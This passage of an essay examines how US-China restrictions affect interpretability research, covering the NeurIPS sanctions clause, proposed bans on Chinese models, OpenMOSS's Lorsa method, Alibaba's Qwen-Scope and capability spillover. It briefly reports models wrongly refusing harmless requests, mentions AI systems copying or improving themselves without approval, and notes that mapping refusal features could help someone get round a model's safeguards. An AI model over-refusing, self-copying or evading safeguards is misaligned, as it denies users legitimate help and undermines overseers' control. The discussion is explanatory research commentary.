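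NeurIPS reversed its position within four days of publishing the clause. In an apology still on its home page at the end of November, NeurIPS (2026) explains that the tool covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blames a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the new link leads to a Treasury list of sanctioned people and companies. The organisers said they had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

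The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found in April that CAST still refused to count papers from NeurIPS 2026. A young Chinese interpretability researcher whose career depends on such assessments has a good reason to submit elsewhere. The effect on attendance could be large, but it is not yet clear because the conference opens on 6 December. At ICLR, another leading AI conference, mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contribution from the top 50 institutions in 2026, according to Ling's *'Basically a Chinese racket'*. Not all Chinese researchers have left NeurIPS, whose organising committee still includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

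Even if the first wording had stood, it would have done little to keep knowledge from Huawei. Huawei's staff could not have submitted papers, but they could still have read everyone else's, which NeurIPS puts online for free. Interpretability researchers would have missed any work Huawei might have presented. The clause applied only to sanctioned institutions, but CAST's response affected Chinese scholars in general.

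### American limits on Chinese models

Some American lawmakers want to restrict the use of models from China. In April 2026 two House committees began an investigation by sending letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). On 20 November the committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report with 12 recommendations.

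US lawmakers want to ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work done under federal contracts. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they would also remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. None of this is law yet, although the government had already banned DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies' systems.

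The ban's effect on interpretability research depends largely on whether a contract or a grant funds the work. A doctoral student who studies Alibaba's Qwen models on an ordinary National Science Foundation grant could probably continue, but a company that tests models for a federal agency could not use Qwen in that work. The effect on NDIF, which hosts DeepSeek-R1 with federal money, is less certain. If lawmakers counted its computers as federal systems, or later extended the ban to research grants, academics who can't afford to run DeepSeek-R1 themselves would lose a way to study it.

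A ban without an exemption for research could also undermine the chairs' aim. They warn that ordinary security tests may miss dangerous functions in Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds this part of the report vague and suspects the warning applies to any AI system. Either way, examining a model's activations is one of the few ways to look for behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and a federal contractor can't do that without running the model.

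Ordinary researchers will probably keep their access to Chinese models. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues that a complete ban could conflict with constitutional protection of speech because the models are freely available online. He recommends purchasing rules instead. But organisations sometimes give up a model before any law requires it. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". A cautious university might do the same.

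The chairs also propose a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power and shared infrastructure for testing. Uren prefers this approach to simply obstructing Chinese models. The programme could give interpretability researchers good replacements for those models, especially if it released training data and checkpoints as well as weights. But the chairs mainly want to match the price and performance that American companies now get from Chinese models.

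### Chinese limits on releasing models

China may itself restrict the supply of models. In mid-2026 its Ministry of Commerce talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that the limits could include open-weight models.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. The draft covers core technology, including weights and source code, for models trained on data that the government considers important. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives the thresholds as two trillion parameters, 10²⁶ training operations, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. Public consultation ended on 15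 November. In the meantime, companies must register certain transfers of the listed technologies before making them (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

The draft does not cover open-source technology and research that are already public, and the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* names Kimi K3 as a model large enough to be covered. Its weights should be exempt because Moonshot AI has already published them, but its successor might need a licence. Under the withdrawn American rule, developers could avoid licensing by publishing, whereas Chinese developers might need permission before publishing, and officials could later make that permission harder to get.

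The draft would have little effect on beginners, because the small Qwen models they can run have far fewer than two trillion parameters. A popular one might still be covered, since the rankings can include usage. The draft would mainly affect researchers who want to test findings from small models on an open model close to the frontier, including researchers in countries that have no dispute with China. They could keep studying K3, but it would fall further behind the frontier each month if Beijing refused to license its successors.

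## What the field receives from Chinese researchers and models

Interpretability research would lose models if the Chinese government licensed fewer large ones for release, and it would lose people and their ideas if the US government kept Chinese researchers out of American projects and conferences. Most of the available figures cover AI as a whole, so the size of either loss is partly a guess. The clearest evidence comes from one group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University in Shanghai, because it has worked on some of the same problems as Anthropic and publishes its code.

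### OpenMOSS

OpenMOSS's interpretability project, which Zhengfu He leads, has built on American work from early on. Its main software library, *Llamascopium*, relies heavily on TransformerLens and takes much of its design from an early version of SAELens. In October 2024 the group released *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 sparse autoencoders for Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders covered every layer, as Gemma Scope's had a few months before.

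The group has also had ideas of its own. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, inserted autoencoders and transcoders into a model so that, apart from the choice of where to attend, its computation became a set of plain sums. They could then calculate each component's contribution exactly. Anthropic's circuit tracing, which appeared ten months later, depends on the same simplification, and Anthropic cites the Fudan paper. OpenMOSS also compared transformers with Mamba, a different design of language model, and found similar features and circuits in both. In another project, it followed features through saved stages of training, the kind of study that Pythia's checkpoints were made for. ICLR accepted papers on both projects.

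### What circuit tracing left out

Circuit tracing takes a model's attention patterns as given, which for some prompts leaves out the most interesting part of the computation. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The original graph for this prompt has a strong arrow from features for "Sally" to the answer "Sally". It shows that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but not how the attention heads singled out that word.

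A head chooses words by scoring them. If *x* is the activation at the current word and *y* the activation at an earlier word, the score is

*x*ᵀ*Wy*

where *W* is a grid of numbers the head learned in training. The head then gives most of its attention to the words with the highest scores. Because *x* and *y* are each roughly a sum of features, the score multiplies out into one term for every pair of features, one from each word:

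(activity of the first feature) × (activity of the second) × (how strongly the head matches the two)

If these were 2, 3 and 0.5 (invented numbers), the pair would add 3 to the score. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs drew the head's attention to a word.

In the Aunt Sally sentence, Kamath and colleagues found heads that favoured any name, especially the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally", but only where these heads compute their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

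The calculation explains each word's score separately. But words compete for a head's attention, so it may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores of other words. Kamath and colleagues can find such effects by hand but have no automatic way to flag them.

### A replacement for attention

OpenMOSS approached the problem differently. Individual heads are hard to interpret, and one earlier attempt failed for more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2. A likely reason is that one head does several unrelated jobs while a single job is spread over several heads, much as neurons mix unrelated concepts. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, did for attention what sparse autoencoders do for neurons. (This He leads the Fudan project and is not the He who trained autoencoders at Alibaba.)

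Their method, Lorsa, replaces each attention layer with thousands of much simpler heads. At word *i*, each new head computes a single number:

*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ (*w* · *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ⱼ is the activation at word *j*, *w* is the one pattern the head reads, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the share of the head's attention that goes from word *i* to word *j*. The sum covers word *i* and every word before it. The head then writes one fixed pattern into the model, at strength *z*ᵢ. An ordinary head in Llama 3.1 8B can write 128 independent patterns, which is why it is so hard to tell what the head does.

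Each attention layer of that model has 32 heads. Lorsa uses about 32,000, but at any word only the 128 with the largest *z* add to the output. Training adjusts the new heads until their combined output is close to the original layer's. Since *z*ᵢ is a sum over earlier words, a researcher can see how much each word contributed to it.

For example, when Llama 3.1 8B is given "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more heads do the same for 62.

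He and colleagues also found Lorsa versions of known heads, including the Name Movers from the GPT-2 study. About a quarter of the units that Lorsa learned were spread across several of the original heads, so a researcher examining those heads one at a time would probably have missed them.

The researchers had a language model label the new heads, then scored the labels to test whether people could understand the heads. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M, Lorsa did better in 6, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. Being as easy to label as an autoencoder feature is a modest achievement, given the doubts about autoencoders. Lorsa is also trained only to match attention's output, so it might produce the same output while attending for different reasons.

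Anthropic had tried something similar. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe training a wide layer of simple heads to imitate an attention layer. Some of the heads made sense, but the team met training problems it couldn't solve and turned to narrower experiments. It thought the approach would probably work but wouldn't be easy. The Anthropic team had tried to simplify both the half of each head that chooses words and the half that carries information. He and colleagues simplified only the second half, because performance fell sharply when they shrank the first. This may explain the different results, although the designs also differed in other ways.

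In February 2026 OpenMOSS combined Lorsa and transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models, which cover both attention and the layers of neurons. Neuronpedia made these available for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, in April. Lin and colleagues used the Dallas prompt to introduce the release. The graph now shows attention heads as triangles among the circles for ordinary features, and selecting a triangle shows the pairs of features that led that head to attend where it did. Anyone can make such a graph, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* credits the Fudan team.

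Without OpenMOSS, the field would probably have lost months of progress on one important problem, explaining attention, and possibly more if replacing attention turns out to be the better approach. It would still have had a method, because Anthropic published one in July 2025, more than six months before OpenMOSS's complete replacement models, and demonstrated it on a closed model. But it would have lacked a working replacement for attention, which a well-funded laboratory had tried to build and then put aside, and the free tool built on that replacement.

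Kamath and colleagues considered two related designs that add new components at each attention layer. They decided against both because small errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. A complete replacement model could have the same problem, especially for a model much deeper than Qwen3-1.7B.

### How much outside research uses Qwen

OpenMOSS began by studying an American model, and many researchers outside China now study Alibaba's Qwen models. Hanna and Piotrowski, who wrote the public circuit-tracing code, released transcoders for one of these models in August 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-4B*. David Chanin, who works on SAELens, has trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5. The instructions for Zach Goldfine's replication software suggest starting with a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop.

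The models on Neuronpedia in November 2026 give a rough idea of the balance.

| Developer | Models hosted | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 21 | Gemma 2, 3 and 4 |
| Alibaba | 12 | Qwen2.5, 3, 3.5 and 3.6 |
| Meta | 3 | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | GPT-2 small, gpt-oss-20B and a small model for Python code |
| Ai2 | 2 | Olmo 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | V4-Flash |
| EleutherAI | 1 | Pythia-70M |

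Chinese companies made 13 of the 43 models, or 30%. The count covers only what one site hosts, so it doesn't show how often people use each model, and one enthusiast can add several. Google's total is high partly because its own staff trained the Gemma Scope tools. Still, Qwen is clearly the field's second family of models, well ahead of Llama.

The tools come from China less often. Neuronpedia, an American site, lists 37 releases (sets of features, transcoders or other analysis tools) and credits three to OpenMOSS, a Shanghai group, and one to Alibaba. Some of the other 33 may have Chinese contributors, since the list gives many contributors' names without their affiliations. One of the OpenMOSS releases covers a version of Llama, an American model, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further.

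Alibaba's interpretability work includes Qwen-Scope and a separate set of autoencoders from He and colleagues. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen3-1.7B's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the model kept most of its performance in the first two layers, did much worse in the next few, and gradually recovered in the deeper ones. Autoencoders for attention generally did worse than those for other parts of the model, which is another reason to want something like Lorsa. They also used individual features to make Qwen refuse requests, but their test counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so it could have included apologies followed by full answers.

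### Papers from China and papers written together

AI safety is the closest field to interpretability with published figures on each country's share of research. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted English-language articles on AI safety published from 2019 to 2024.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one author there | 6,772 | 11,829 |
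| Share of all AI safety articles | 12% | 21% |
| Growth from 2019 to 2024 | 365% | 66% |
| Average citations per article | 35.5 | 48.1 |
| Share in a smaller set of heavily cited articles | 16% | 30% |

China's output grew much faster than America's, so its share by 2024 was probably above 12%. Tsinghua University in Beijing produced 588 of the articles, second to Carnegie Mellon's 646, and had more articles in the heavily cited set than any other institution.

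These figures may be a poor guide to interpretability. "AI safety" also includes work that need not involve interpretability, such as protecting image classifiers from deliberately misleading inputs. And much of interpretability's growth came from fellowships in Berkeley and London, jobs at a few companies, and posts on English-language forums. Both factors would tend to make China's share of interpretability research lower than its share of AI safety research. But the Observatory's count stops in 2024, before Lorsa, Qwen-Scope and Alibaba's other autoencoders appeared.

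China is stronger in AI research overall than in interpretability. AI World, which maps AI research around the world, analysed the affiliations on every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented, according to The Wire China. Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor, and Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences came third and fourth. A team led by Qwen researchers wrote one of the three best papers. If even a small fraction of China's AI researchers moved into interpretability, the country's contribution could grow quickly. The shortage of mentors that holds back Western fellowships may matter less in China, where so many university groups already work on language models.

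Researchers in the United States and China co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025), which uses the Observatory's data. Excluding Chinese institutions would have disrupted a good deal of American research too.

That total probably overstates the ties in interpretability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021. They describe the period since 2022 as "strategic bifurcation", with the research networks around the two countries separating. The mechanistic interpretability community grew mostly in those later years, so its researchers may have formed fewer ties with China than people in older branches of AI. If so, they have less to lose from a break, but they have also missed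 whatever those ties would have produced.

OpenMOSS's work suggests that exchange between research groups can matter even when they don't write papers together. The Lorsa paper lists only researchers at Fudan or the Shanghai Innovation Institute, so a count of international co-authorships would miss it. But the project used Pythia and Llama, tested its method against attention heads that Western researchers had found, and produced a tool that an American site now hosts. The groups read each other's papers and reuse each other's code without having to meet.

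### Chinese researchers in the United States

In a count by institution, a Chinese doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon counts toward the United States total. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* reports that American companies and institutions rely heavily on talent from China. At NeurIPS 2025, one employer with offices in San Jose, Seattle and Beijing had recruiters who spoke English and Chinese.

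Because of these researchers, the effect of a restriction depends on whether it applies to institutions or to citizens. A rule against institutions in China would affect at most the 12% of safety articles that have an author there, and some of those articles would go ahead without that co-author. A rule against Chinese citizens would affect the same articles and also part of the American 21%. Nobody seems to have measured how large that part is for interpretability. Such a rule would affect current doctoral students, and losing them would hurt American groups sooner than a drop in papers from Shanghai would.

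### What others could replace

Someone who wanted to exclude China could fairly argue that the field would have most of its methods anyway. Researchers outside China developed path patching, circuit tracing and natural language autoencoders, and OpenMOSS's best work extends these methods. Researchers outside China also built TransformerLens, SAELens, NNsight, Pythia and Gemma Scope. *Llama Scope* covers Llama 3.1 8B, but EleutherAI has also supplied a set of autoencoders for that model, so American researchers would still have had some to use.

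This is a good argument about the past but a weaker one about the future, because China's research output is growing quickly and OpenMOSS had been contributing to circuit tracing for only two years when Neuronpedia adopted its tool. A group usually repeats and extends other people's methods before it invents many of its own. If the field excluded a group at that stage, it would lose little of what it already has, but it would give up whatever the group would have gone on to do.

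Replacing Qwen as a practice model would be fairly easy. Students could learn just as well on Gemma 3, with Google's analysis tools, or on the fully open Olmo 3. European models would take more work because someone would have to make the tools first. None of the 43 models on Neuronpedia comes from a European company.

Researchers who switched would still have to train new autoencoders, relabel the features and repeat experiments before they could compare results, because an autoencoder for Qwen doesn't work on Gemma. For small models, this would take weeks of work and perhaps thousands of dollars for each set of tools. Armstrong and colleagues have translated refusal directions between model families, which suggests that researchers could transfer some findings with less time and money, because they would still have their copies of Qwen to translate from.

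Losing a whole family of models would also make it harder to test whether a finding is general or peculiar to a few developers' models. If a circuit appears in both Gemma and Llama, it might reflect something American companies share, such as similar training data. Finding it in Qwen as well makes that explanation less likely.

American policy may lead to more substitutes for Chinese models. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country needs to develop more open-source models to counter China, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If American companies released strong open models at every size, research on methods would depend less on Alibaba's decisions.

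But researchers can't substitute Gemma for Qwen when they want to understand Qwen itself. The same report notes that Chinese models have gained ground with American companies, so people outside China increasingly use products built on them. Understanding why such a product refuses a request, or whether it hides something, requires studying the model inside it. The need is greatest for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because studying a smaller American model would not answer the same questions, however good the tools for studying it were.

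## What a rival national programme gains from open interpretability work

Chinese groups supply the field with models and ideas, and they also use its published work. The engineers who train Qwen can read the same papers on circuits and download the same libraries as anyone else. Americans worry about capability spillover, the use of interpretability findings to make models more powerful or cheaper to build, more than about Chinese groups learning to explain their models. Amodei wants the United States to keep a lead over China while interpretability matures, and spillover could shorten that lead.

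### Induction heads and cheaper designs

The standard example of spillover involves induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated sequence. After A B C A B, a model tends to predict C, because C followed B the first time. In a small model, this takes two attention heads in successive layers, as Barez and colleagues explain. The earlier head copies information from each token to the next position, so the activation at C contains a trace of the B before it. At the second B, the later head, called the induction head, matches B to the trace at C and raises C's score as the next token.

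Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt. The evidence was causal for small models made only of attention layers and correlational for larger models.

This interested people who wanted to replace attention. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model avoids the comparisons by keeping a running summary *s* of the text so far:

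*s*ᵢ = *Ms*ᵢ₋₁ + *Nu*ᵢ

where *u*ᵢ is the input at token *i*, and *M* and *N* are learned numbers. The work grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but in 2022 such models were clearly worse at language than transformers. If attention is useful mainly because it makes induction heads possible, a cheaper replacement has to do what induction heads do.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving small two-layer models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears twice in a string of symbols, and the model must give the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2".

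| Type of layer | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier design) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D (earlier design) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 (their new design) | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded from the failures that the earlier designs could not reliably recall what came after a particular event or compare tokens far apart. They built the H3 layer to do both. One part of the layer holds the last few tokens, another can store something for the rest of the text, and multiplications between them act as gates. In the recall example, one gate lets "2" into the long-term store because the previous token was "a", and another releases it when "a" appears again.

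H3 also did better than the earlier designs on real text. The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the earlier designs and 20.6 for a transformer with about 125 million parameters. A hybrid of H3 with two ordinary attention layers beat the transformer, at 19.6. However, Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, so keeping some attention accounts for most of the hybrid's success.

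*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) then generalised H3 into a design without attention. The paper describes its test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and it used harder versions of the recall and induction tasks to find where each design failed. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, Hyena's replacement for attention ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

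Both papers credit interpretability mainly for the tests. Fu and colleagues designed H3 to pass them, but they took its components from earlier state space models and from linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute. A separate algorithm called FlashConv made H3 fast on real chips. Research on induction heads gave the designers a good explanation of what earlier state space models lacked, which probably saved them time. Nobody can say how much, because an engineer comparing those models with attention models might have noticed the same weakness.

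Neither design has displaced the transformer, but most of Kimi K3's layers keep a fixed-size summary, much as a state space model would, instead of using ordinary attention. That isn't evidence that Kimi K3 drew on research into induction heads, because linear attention keeps a similar summary and existed before H3, which borrowed from it. It does suggest that Chinese companies value attention that needs less computation, and American chip controls give them a further reason to want it.

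H3 and Hyena came largely from Stanford, and American companies could use them as early as anyone. If a published idea puts every developer three months ahead, China gets no closer to the United States. But the United States gives up a chance to extend its lead, and everyone has three months less to make the models safe.

### Whether spillover grows as the field succeeds

Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan in 2023 that interpretability had so far affected capabilities fairly little, and he thought it had done little for safety either. He gave induction heads as an example of a direct effect that concerned him. He thought indirect effects, such as helping to build a field that later produces a useful insight, were too hard to track, and that worrying about them would paralyse people. He especially wanted newcomers to relax, since an unmentored first project is very unlikely to advance capabilities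 by accident.

Hobbhahn and Chan were less reassured by the lack of spillover. They thought it likely that the more a tool helps with safety, the more it can help with capabilities, so the lack of spillover might only mean that the tools were still poor. Lucius, a respondent who gave only a first name, argued that to align a model properly or detect deception in it, researchers might need to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. Anyone who understood that much could probably also build much better models, he argued, because engineers found today's designs largely by guesswork and have no reason to think them close to the best possible. Another participant compared neural networks to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs.

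On this view, learning how a network works also helps people improve it. This is a serious objection to relying on past experience, and Nanda accepts much of it. He expected that if the field achieved its ambitious goals, its work would be valuable for both purposes, though still far better on balance than most capabilities research.

But a finding can help both safety and capabilities work and still matter much more to one of them. A company that wants a stronger model can also buy chips, collect data or test many variations and keep the best. Someone who wants to know whether a model is hiding its aims has few alternatives to looking inside, so a new way to look may be more useful to them. However, far more people work on capabilities, and they may find a use for the same paper sooner. Casper, another of the respondents, added that some techniques for making networks more interpretable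 tend to make them worse at their tasks. The one-path objection is therefore a good reason to expect more spillover as the field succeeds, but it doesn't establish that the harm will exceed the benefit.

Potts gives more examples of spillover, though he offers them to defend the field. He says that long study of attention, including its extreme values and the tokens that attract it for no obvious reason, led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Early transformers marked each word with its absolute position in the text. Researchers studied how the models used these marks, found the method's limits, and developed other schemes that helped make today's very long prompts possible. An official trying to protect an American lead could see the same examples as advances given away to rivals.

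Potts defines interpretability broadly. He admits that much of this analysis was ad hoc and relied on intuition, and little of it would meet the narrow definition of mechanistic work that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. A restriction on research into circuits and autoencoders would not have covered most of it.

### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba has since used sparse autoencoders directly in model development. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released 14 groups of autoencoders covering every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The paper argues that interpretability should become a practical tool for controlling, auditing and improving models. Alibaba Cloud said in its announcement that interpretability could be "one of the core engines driving model evolution".

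One training use concerns a fault in which a model drops Chinese words into an answer in another language. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model good answers but doesn't explicitly penalise a stray word. Deng and colleagues looked for features that are much more active on Chinese text than on other languages. They found that the value of such a feature rises over the tokens just before the model switches to Chinese. They therefore added a penalty during fine-tuning:

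total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × Σ max(0, *f* − *α*)

Here *f* is a Chinese feature's value on text in another language, *α* is its average for that language, and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. If the feature averages 0.2 on French and reaches 1.5 in one passage (invented numbers), it adds 1.3 to the sum, and training adjusts the model to lower the feature's value.

The resulting product improvement was modest. With the larger of two training sets, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers containing stray Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%, and the share containing stray Korean fell from 0.36% to zero. For Qwen3-8B, stray Chinese fell less, from 0.96% to 0.66%, compared with 0.70% for another penalty-based method the team tested. With the smaller training set, some of Qwen3-8B's general benchmark scores rose and others fell, by up to three points.

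Steering, which alters a model's activations while it generates text, can correct the same fault without retraining. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Deng and colleagues found a strongly active Chinese-language feature, suppressed it, and got an answer in English. In another, they amplified a feature for classical Chinese, and a story in modern Chinese continued in a literary style. These are single cases, and the team gives no success rates.

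The team used steering to create bad examples for reinforcement learning. Models occasionally repeat themselves endlessly, but so rarely that ordinary reinforcement learning has few chances to discourage it. In each group of practice answers, the team amplified features linked to repetition so that one answer would probably repeat endlessly, and training then penalised that answer. This reduced endless repetition much further than ordinary reinforcement learning did in all three models tested. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, also gained 5.8 points on a test of multilingual mathematics, compared with 1.1 from ordinary training, though its results on other benchmarks were mixed.

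The team had first tried and failed to steer models towards better answers. Steering couldn't make a model reason correctly through several steps, and it risked making the text less fluent. So far, the features have been much better at removing faults than at adding abilities. The features may also make development cheaper. Deng and colleagues used them to estimate how redundant a benchmark's questions are without running a panel of models on it. The estimates ranked 17 benchmarks by redundancy much as full testing did, with a correlation of about 0.85.

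Much of this rests on published work from outside China. Deng and colleagues cite early autoencoder papers by Cunningham and by Anthropic's researchers. They follow a paper by Leo Gao and others at OpenAI to reduce the number of features that never activate, and use Samuel Marks's public code as a guide for filtering out extreme activations. To check that Chinese features cause the language fault, they subtracted those features' directions from the activations, citing a 2024 paper on refusal by Nanda, Nina Panickssery and others, among other work. Alibaba's team and its academic collaborators developed the penalty.

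Qwen-Scope is therefore a clear case of spillover into a Chinese company's development work. To prevent it, researchers would have had to keep sparse autoencoders secret from 2023, when several groups were already working on them independently. Alibaba's team also tested its penalty on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and published the method, so Google and Meta can use it too. American companies also use interpretability in development, as Anthropic did with Claude's language fault.

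### Why a rival's gain might be welcome

People outside China who use products built on Qwen benefit if its models are easier to inspect. Alibaba trained the autoencoders on samples of its own pretraining data, which outsiders don't have. Deng and colleagues suggest that others might use the features to look for deception, hidden objectives or vulnerability to jailbreaks. An American auditor could use them to check a Chinese model that an American company had already installed.

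The team also used features to improve safety training. It drew on a finding by Lindsey and colleagues that training a model to refuse mostly links the model's existing concept of harm to refusing. The team looked for safety-related features that existing examples never activated, and wrote targeted examples to activate them. Fine-tuning with 4,000 ordinary and 4,000 targeted examples gave 77.75% accuracy on a safety test, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 ordinary examples and 78.75% for 120,000.

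The component scores are less reassuring. The targeted examples reduced wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 34.5% to 20.5%, but the success rate of harmful requests rose slightly, from 22% to 24%.

A broader argument is that a serious AI accident would affect more than one country. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a country could similarly share a technique that reliably stops AI systems from copying or improving themselves without approval, provided it reveals nothing sensitive.

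They then ask how risky it would be for rivals to cooperate in four areas of AI safety. They consider whether this could advance capabilities everywhere, help one side catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to commit sabotage.

| Area | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Less challenging |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Less challenging |
| Shared infrastructure, such as software and computers | More challenging |
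| Methods for testing models | More challenging |

Interpretability is not one of the four areas. Bucknall and colleagues come closest when they cite NNsight and NDIF as an example of software for certain kinds of safety research, which they count as infrastructure. They rate infrastructure's risk of advancing capabilities as minimal to moderate, because developers already have so much of it, and its risks of exposing secrets and enabling harm as moderate. They leave the specific benefits of cooperation in each area to later research. Their paper supports the general idea that rivals can share some safety work, but it can't settle whether that includes interpretability.

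The nuclear precedent only partly fits interpretability. A lock on a warhead makes an accident less likely without making the warhead more powerful, but the same autoencoder can help engineers both inspect a model and improve it. A company also has to choose to look for dangerous behaviour and act on what it finds, and most of the uses Alibaba advertises are for making better products.

A rival programme might use open interpretability work in ways that people abroad would not welcome. Deng and colleagues used labelled examples to turn a few features into a detector of toxic English text, without further training. It scored above 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. The same method could probably detect political dissent if given different examples. Sharing tools that show what a model is doing still seems worth the risk, because accidents with Chinese models endanger everyone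 and the product gains have been small so far. The case for sharing would be weaker if a future method made models much more capable.

### General methods and unreleased models

Decisions about what to publish can treat general methods separately from findings about a particular model. Activation patching, circuit tracing and the training of autoencoders are general methods, which work on many models whose internals a researcher can access. A finding about a company's unreleased model can reveal information that a general method does not. Anthropic's explanation of Claude's language fault, for instance, revealed something about how the company assembled its training data. A detailed map of the features that make a new model refuse could help someone get round its safeguards, and an explanation of why it reasons well could help a competitor reproduce the result. Such findings are more likely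 than general methods to help a rival catch up, because otherwise only the leading company would know them.

Training new interpretability researchers requires the general methods and small public models to practise on. Students can't check claims about the internals of an unreleased Claude model, and ARENA, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows programme train people mostly on open models. A laboratory could therefore keep the details of its newest model private without losing many future researchers. It would lose some of the striking results that attract people to the subject, though it could often demonstrate a new method on an open model instead, as Anthropic has done with Gemma. Secrecy would reduce outside scrutiny of the unreleased model more than it would reduce recruitment.

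Induction heads fall on the public side of this division. They were a finding about transformers in general, the best evidence for them came from small models, and Barez and colleagues still use them as a case study for readers learning the field. A rule that protected only unreleased models would not have kept the finding from the designers of H3 and Hyena. Keeping such a general finding private would have required something like Soares's closed community or Hobbhahn and Chan's early circulation among trusted people, which would also have kept it from most newcomers.
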